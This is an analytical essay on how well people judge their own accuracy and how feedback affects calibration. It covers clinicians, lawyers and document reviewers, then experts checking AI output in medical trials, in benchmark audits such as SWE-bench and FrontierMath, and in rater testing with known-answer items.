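Larrick and Feiler add that the task has to be predictable, because experience can't teach people about relationships that don't exist. Predictability is necessary for accurate judgements but not for calibrated ones. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, but anyone can be perfectly calibrated about it by giving heads a 50% chance. Oskamp's readers may have had an impossible task, but if they had learned from earlier cases that they got about a quarter of such questions right, they could have rated their confidence at about 25%.

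Clinicians seldom learn whether their diagnoses were right. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* explains that a misdiagnosed patient may never receive the correct diagnosis, and if another doctor makes it, the first may not hear about it. Some physicians learn of an error only when they run into a colleague or receive a malpractice subpoena. Patients harmed by an error may avoid the physician responsible, and few hospitals now perform autopsies often enough to reveal what was missed. Physicians may also take the lack of feedback as a sign that they were right.

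Lawyers offer a partial test of this explanation because they learn how their cases end. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty et al., 2010) asked 481 American lawyers to state a minimum goal for a case heading for trial and their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to think of reasons they might fail made no difference. Knowing the outcome is apparently not enough to improve calibration when it arrives months later, each case differs from the last, and the lawyer can blame a judge or a witness for a bad result. It is also possible that lawyers are paid to be optimistic and gave the answer they would give a client.

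### Experiments with feedback

Forecasters differ from physicians and lawyers in many ways, so their good calibration can't show that feedback is the cause. Experiments that give feedback to some people and not to others are better evidence.

Some experiments suggest that feedback improves calibration. In 1980 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer sets of 200 general-knowledge questions and give the probability that each answer was right, then showed them in detail how their confidence compared with their results. People who started out overconfident improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first session. This suggests that people don't need years of feedback. But the questions were all of one kind, and the participants may have learned mainly to use lower numbers.

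Experiments on whether feedback improves clinicians' calibration have given mixed results. In a study by Nederhand and colleagues, physicians and medical students who saw the correct diagnosis after each of three practice cases were better calibrated on three new ones. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) tried to extend this finding to harder cases by having 69 Dutch general practice residents diagnose 12 written cases. Half the residents saw the correct diagnosis after each case and compared it with their own.

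The residents' average diagnostic accuracy was only 42%, and feedback did not reliably reduce either their overconfidence or the size of the errors in their confidence. Residents who received feedback were more underconfident than the others on cases they diagnosed correctly, but about equally overconfident on cases they got wrong. They had apparently reacted to their mistakes by becoming more cautious in general.

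The published averages suggest that feedback may even have made confidence less informative. The table shows ratings on a nine-point scale.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.49 | 5.30 | 1.19 |
| Feedback | 5.90 | 5.11 | 0.79 |

Kuhn and colleagues didn't test whether the two differences differ, and with so few cases per resident, the narrowing could be due to chance. But feedback is supposed to widen the difference.

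They also suggest a less flattering explanation for the earlier success. Nederhand's cases were easy, so a physician who learned that she had diagnosed the practice cases correctly could give high ratings from then on. She would be well calibrated on the new cases without having assessed any of them, but she would be overconfident when she reached a hard one.

A larger experiment found a benefit that is hard to interpret. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), Dutch medical interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. They received either no feedback, feedback on whether each answer was right, or the correct diagnosis with an explanation. The 116 interns who finished then diagnosed ten new X-rays without help.

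| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Correct on the next 10 | Average confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | +8 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | −1 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% | −4 |

Both kinds of feedback removed the overconfidence, but mostly by making the interns better at reading X-rays. Accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points and confidence by about 6. An intern who learned to recognise a collapsed lung but otherwise rated her confidence much as before would show the same improvement in bias. Staal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the interns became better at estimating their confidence.

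They also measured how closely interns' average confidence matched their average accuracy. Confidence accounted for 5% of the differences in accuracy among interns without feedback, 12% with right-or-wrong feedback and 19% with explanations. Feedback therefore made it somewhat easier to identify the better interns by their confidence. This measure does not show whether an intern was more confident about the X-rays she had read correctly. On the difficult X-rays, confidence accounted for almost none of the differences in any group, though the test included only two of these.

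Other remedies give clinicians a specific task. In the review by Aiyer and colleagues, asking clinicians to consider alternative diagnoses improved both accuracy and calibration in one study, whereas asking them to reflect on their decision did not help. The lawyers who listed reasons for failure got no benefit, so specific instructions don't always work.

The experiments suggest that feedback can correct general overconfidence, especially when the new cases resemble the old ones. Neither the X-ray experiment nor the one with general practitioners shows that feedback teaches people to recognise which cases they have got wrong.

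### A specialist who approves documents

A specialist who reviews long documents, such as contracts, safety reports or planning applications, lacks nearly everything that helps a forecaster. She reads relatively few, and no two are alike. A fault may take years to cause trouble, and by then other people have acted on the document and the cause is open to dispute. She usually signs her name or writes "approved", which doesn't record how sure she was.

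The feedback a clinician gets is one-sided. Suppose she approves 200 reports in a year and is 95% sure of each. Twenty contain a serious fault that she missed, so she is right 90% of the time. If she hears about only one in ten of those faults, she learns of two. She then seems to have been right in 198 of 200 cases, or 99%, and concludes that 95% was too cautious. Experience would therefore make her more overconfident, even if she remembered every outcome she heard about and drew the obvious conclusion.

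She learns even less from the documents she rejects, because their writers change the passages she objected to and nobody finds out whether the originals would have caused harm.

Even perfect feedback would take a long time to correct a reviewer's calibration. She would need the outcomes of about 150 approvals to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 95% one with reasonable confidence. Someone who reviews one long document a week would need about three years to collect them, while a forecaster would need a few months.

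Her employer could supply some of the missing feedback by having a second specialist recheck a random sample of her approvals. The sample has to include documents she felt sure about, because rechecking only the doubtful ones would never reveal a confident mistake. Before each recheck, she would also need to write down the probability that she was right, preferably for separate parts of the document, since she would learn little from one number for 200 pages. Judging by the medical experiments, this would probably bring her average confidence closer to her real success rate, but she might still not know which approvals were likely to be wrong.

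A reviewer who has not understood a document may not feel that anything is missing. In *My confidence in the diagnosis is low* (2026), physicians who were unsure of a diagnosis coped better with the uncertainty if they were confident in how they had approached it. If the reviewer has followed every step of her procedure, she has a similar source of reassurance, whether or not she understood the document.

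## Experts checking the output of AI systems

Hospitals and software companies ask specialists to approve an AI system's work, such as a reply to a patient or a change to a program. AI developers also use expert raters, specialists who judge whether a system's output is correct or good. People who rely on these approvals assume that specialists know when they have really verified an output. This assumes more than the reading experiments tested, because a reader can fully understand an output and still not notice that it is wrong.

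### What verifying an output takes

Suppose an AI system drafts a reply telling a patient to take 50 mg of a drug twice a day, and the correct dose is 5 mg. Understanding the sentence takes no expertise, but to catch the error, a physician has to remember the usual dose or look it up. If she finds nothing wrong, she has to judge whether she has checked thoroughly enough to approve the reply.

The reading experiments mostly measured how well people judge their own understanding. Some, including the 1982 experiments and the study of young soccer experts, also tested whether readers found planted contradictions. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but nothing else in the reply contradicts the wrong dose. None of the experiments asked readers whether they had searched well enough. Even the students told to look for contradictions rated only their understanding.

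It is hard to judge whether a search was good enough because the checker finds nothing both when the text has no faults and when she has missed one. Let *q* be the share of outputs that contain a fault and *d* the share of those faults that the checker finds. If she never objects to a good output, then:

chance that an approved output is faulty = *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

She can't infer either number from how clear or convincing an output seems. She may be able to estimate *q* from the system's record, but to estimate *d* she has to hear about the faults she missed, and specialists rarely get that feedback.

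### Errors in drafted replies to patients

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

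epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the errors adequately, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. If these ranges give the results for each of the four drafts, at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. Editing is therefore poor evidence that a physician verified a draft.

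All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. 75% of the physicians found the drafts safe, so at least 14 of the 15 who thought so had sent a faulty reply. This suggests overconfidence, but they gave their opinion of the drafts in general, which doesn't show whether they felt less sure of the four faulty drafts than of the other 14.

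The formula shows how much misjudging *d* can matter. Four of 18 drafts were faulty, and the physicians caught about 30% of the errors. If they objected to none of the good drafts, about one in six of the drafts they accepted was faulty. A physician who believed she caught 90% of errors would estimate that share at about 3%.

### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them could see correct recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

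Physicians offered only correct recommendations by ChatGPT scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those offered some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both were offered correct advice, then the second group's top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases where ChatGPT's recommendation was wrong. Not all of these physicians had seen the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

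The trial report attributes the lower scores to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. But the comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its scores above what physicians achieve alone. Part of the difference could therefore come from the benefit of good advice, and measuring that part would require a third group with no AI. All the physicians had AI training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Both outcomes measured accuracy, so the trial also doesn't show how sure the physicians were when they followed a wrong recommendation.

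Distrusting every recommendation would not solve the problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Some physicians with access may have rejected correct answers, and others may not have asked the right questions.

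People's stated trust in a system is also a poor guide to how they use it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites a study in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a subject expressed more trust in an automated assistant but relied on it less. Asking a physician whether he trusts the drafts may therefore reveal little about how carefully he reads them.

Telling physicians which recommendations to doubt seems to help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the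 other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The lights gave these physicians outside information about where to look, so the improvement doesn't mean that they became better judges of their own checking. Such information is useful when a checker's own sense of doubt is unreliable, but it also makes the checker dependent on the lights. If all four models make the same mistake, the light will be green even though the recommendation especially needs checking.

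### What specialists catch

The case for using experts is that they find faults other people can't. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that people without expertise cannot easily detect invented clinical facts or wrong drug doses in a system's answers. A layperson who reads "50 mg" has nothing to compare it with. Experts can have this advantage even if they are poor judges of what they have missed.

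A study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest measurement of the advantage. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard diagnostic categories. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

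| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced. Even so, the most experienced radiologists rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly, compared with about one in five when the suggestion was right. A hospital that tested its radiologists with a nearly perfect system would conclude that experience adds nothing, because the test would include very few cases in which experience matters.

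Physicians have also found errors that software missed. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) compared language models with physicians at detecting errors in clinical notes. The physicians consistently flagged subtle inconsistencies between cause and effect, which the models often overlooked. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini missed that one note recommended a treatment that didn't fit earlier findings about the patient's circulation. GPT-4.1 caught this error after the researchers showed it relevant examples. Both models are old by now, so the study is better evidence of what physicians can do than of how far they outperform current models.

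Clinicians may also filter out bad drafts by not using them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the drafts that clinicians chose to use contained an average of 0.27 errors, down from 0.69. However, the researchers expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtle errors of clinical reasoning, and they report that their results fitted this expectation. Clinicians can also reject a draft because of its tone or length. If badly written drafts also tend to contain more medical errors, rejecting them will remove some errors that nobody noticed.

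Much of the work specialists do on an AI draft is adapting it rather than correcting errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied nine ophthalmologists who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers themselves, edited AI drafts of others, and for the rest told the AI system what to change. They mostly adapted general answers to local practice and to what their patients expected, which takes expertise that the system lacked. Telling the system what to change took less effort than editing but introduced errors. A physician who reads a draft, asks for a change and receives a new version may feel that she has verified the new version when she has checked only the old one.

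### Spotting an error and being sure of a verdict

An expert's low opinion of an output is different from low confidence in her own verdict. *EduPanel* (2026) measured experts' opinions of the output by asking how much they agreed with the judgements of three AI agents that assess teaching videos. Some of the judgements contained planted errors. Average agreement was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the correct judgements.

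If we pick one planted error and one correct judgement at random, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time, counting ties as half. This share is the AUC (area under the curve). Without ties, it equals the (1 + *G*)/2 used for gamma earlier, so an AUC of .77 corresponds to a gamma of .54. Unlike the earlier gamma, though, this AUC measures how well the experts told good outputs from bad ones. To find out whether the experts knew when they had failed, the researchers would also have had to ask how sure they were of each agreement rating, and compare their confidence in the right ratings with their confidence in the wrong ones.

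The experts could also revise their own ratings of the videos, but they changed only 21% where the system's judgement contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. *EduPanel* takes this as a sign that recognising an error doesn't necessarily lead experts to change their ratings. That is true, but it needn't be a failure, because an expert whose own rating was right should leave it alone when she recognises that the system is wrong. The experts revised about 66 of the 312 ratings in the planted-error condition, and the error misdirected about 11 of those revisions (17%).

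These experts seem to have resisted wrong output much better than the physicians and radiologists did. One possible reason is that they had already made their own ratings and could compare the system's judgement with them. A radiologist who sees a suggested category before deciding has no independent judgement to compare it with. The tasks and the errors also differed, so only an experiment that varied whether experts made their own judgement before or after seeing the system's could show whether the order matters.

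Physicians in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also seem to have sensed that some output was poor. They diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw a language model's response and tried again. They were much more likely to rate biased responses negatively, but after seeing one, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 6 to 5,868. The measure also combines answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse, even though a physician whose first answer was right should keep it after bad advice.

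### Knowing about AI

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who understand how AI systems work are better at knowing when to doubt them, which could make up for a lack of expertise in the subject. In the study, 246 members of the public each solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT-4o, rated their confidence in every answer and then estimated how many they had got right.

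| | Participants' average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| People without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 |

The last row compares participants' estimates of their own scores without AI to the scores of 3,543 other people in an earlier study. The comparison is rough, but participants seem to have overestimated ChatGPT by about four problems and themselves by about two. Much of their error about the joint result could therefore come from their belief about ChatGPT. This resembles self-classification, except that the general belief is that ChatGPT, rather than oneself, is good at the task.

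Their confidence in individual answers averaged 82 out of 100 when the answer was right and 77 when it was wrong, so it was only slightly informative (AUC = .62). This AUC corresponds to a gamma of about .24, below the .36 and .42 that Glenberg and Epstein found for judgements made after answering, though the tasks were very different.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants about three parts of AI literacy: technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more (a correlation of .21), because they gave higher estimates (.17) but did not solve more problems (−.06). The other two parts had no reliable relation to overestimation, and none of the three was reliably related to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The often-quoted finding that AI literacy makes people worse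 judges of their own performance thus concerns absolute accuracy, meaning how close their estimates were to their scores, and technical understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The results followed the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, who could earn money for accurate self-assessment.

The questionnaire measured what people believed they knew about AI. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' reports of their own AI skills predicted neither how they used a language model in a science task nor how well they did. The positive correlation between questionnaire scores and overestimation may therefore mean that believing oneself knowledgeable raises confidence without raising performance, as Golke and colleagues found for readers. Participants didn't have to be experts in logic or law, so the experiment can't show how a lawyer would judge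 the same answers.

### Faults in test sets that experts had approved

AI developers measure their systems with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with answers or automatic tests for marking solutions. Experts checked and approved several of these in advance, but later audits found many faults. The audits therefore provide unusually large records of what experts can miss.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Each task describes a problem, and a model solves it if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after expert software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones, with three engineers reviewing each task independently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently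 solve them over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team checked every issue they raised.

The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. They chose tasks that were likely to be faulty, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, but at least 16% of the 500 tasks have serious faults. The remaining 362 may contain more, because models can solve faulty tasks too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training.

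The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of solving the problem. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. A programmer could fix the problem perfectly and still fail by giving the function another name. Anyone who has seen the original fix, which contains that function, can easily overlook this fault. The description, tests and fix each make sense separately, so a reviewer has to ask what someone without the fix could have known. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

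Approval by three reviewers reduces errors much less if they tend to overlook the same faults. If each reviewer independently missed 30% of faults, only 2.7% would get past all three. If they all missed the same 30%, the second and third reviewers would catch nothing that the first had missed. Agreement among experts can therefore make an organisation more confident without making the approved material much more reliable.

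In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers were much more likely to notice tests that would let an incomplete solution pass. They named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the set, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI thinks the agents undercounted, but reviewers may also be quicker to call a task broken when they know a filter has flagged it.

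Expert checking is no more reliable in mathematics, although answers there are less open to dispute. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. According to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which implies an original total of 350. The error rate was similar in the main set (43%) and among the 50 hardest problems (38%).

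A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Someone who checks an AI system's answer by reading the solution can follow every line and still overlook an unjustified step. Solving the problem again gives them an independent answer to compare with it. People who say they have "checked" or "vetted" an answer may have done either.

All three audits found faults that remained in published sets, but they don't show what the original checkers believed. An engineer who approved a faulty task may have been certain it was sound, or may have thought it slightly doubtful but good enough. In the second case, her doubt would have been useful to know about, but the approval did not record it. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI asked reviewers to pass on cases they had low confidence in, but it did not report how often their confident judgements were wrong.

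### Testing a rater with known answers

An organisation can find out how far to trust its raters by giving them some outputs that other people have already established to be correct or incorrect. Raters must not be able to tell these known-answer items from the rest of their work. For each item, they give a verdict and record how sure they are. Planted errors, like those in the medical trials, are one kind of known-answer item, but correct outputs are needed too, because otherwise a rater who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

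Suppose a rater judges 100 such items. She marks 60 verdicts "sure", of which 54 are right, and 40 "unsure", of which 30 are right. Gamma is calculated from the pairs that contain one right and one wrong verdict with different marks. The right verdict is the "sure" one in 54 × 10 = 540 of these pairs, and the wrong verdict is in 6 × 30 = 180. Her gamma is therefore (540 − 180)/(540 + 180), or .5.

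That is higher than the averages in most of the reading experiments, yet she marked 6 of her 16 errors "sure". If an infallible colleague rechecks the 40 verdicts she marked "unsure", he will correct 10 errors and miss the other 6. Rechecking 40 verdicts at random would correct 6.4 errors on average, so her marks are useful, but they add only 3.6 corrections.

The table compares her (Rater A) with two other invented raters who also get 84 of the 100 verdicts right. To calculate confidence bias, we assume that each rater has told us what probabilities they mean by "sure" and "unsure".

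| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" verdicts that are right | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 42 of 50 |
| "Unsure" verdicts that are right | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 42 of 50 |
| Probability meant by "sure" | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Probability meant by "unsure" | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| Confidence bias (percentage points) | +1 | +11 | 0 |
| Gamma | .5 | .5 | 0 |
| Errors left after rechecking "unsure" verdicts | 6 | 6 | 8 |

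Rater B is overconfident, but this is easy to fix. Anyone who knows his record can read his "sure" as 90% and his "unsure" as 75%, or he can learn to use those numbers himself. This removes the bias but doesn't correct any of his verdicts, and the same 6 errors are still marked "sure".

Rater C has no bias, so a report of average calibration would make her look like the best of the three. But her doubts contain no information about where her errors are, and making her more cautious would only lower both numbers. Her employer needs another way to choose what to recheck, such as a random sample, a second rater who hasn't seen her verdicts, or warnings like the coloured lights in the diagnosis trial. She might also do better with a different procedure, such as working out her own answer before she reads the system's.

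*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compares the confidence judgements of people and language models. In one of its experiments, people, ChatGPT and Gemini were all overconfident, both before and after doing the task, but their relative accuracy was high. Measuring only their bias would have understated how useful their confidence was for sorting right answers from wrong ones.

The number of known-answer items limits what an employer can learn. If a rater gets 6 wrong out of 60 verdicts they were sure of, their true rate of confident error could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. Telling a good rater from a mediocre one takes several hundred items, though far fewer would reveal someone who misses most faults, as the physicians did with the drafted replies.

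The share of faulty items also affects how many errors get through. Suppose a rater finds 70% of faults and never rejects a good output. If half the items are faulty, as in the two trials with ChatGPT, 23% of the outputs she approves will be faulty. If the system she normally checks makes an error in only 2% of its outputs, the figure is 0.6%. She could approve all of that system's outputs without reading them, say she was 98% sure each time, and be perfectly calibrated. Her employer could find out that she had verified nothing only by planting some errors. Even then, she may search harder during a test with many errors than she does on an ordinary day.

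Finally, the known answers have to be right. If 10% of them are wrong, a perfect rater who is always sure will appear to make ten confident errors in every 100 verdicts. The benchmark audits suggest that this rate is realistic even for items that several experts have approved. When a rater confidently disagrees with a known answer, someone should recheck that answer before counting the verdict as a mistake.
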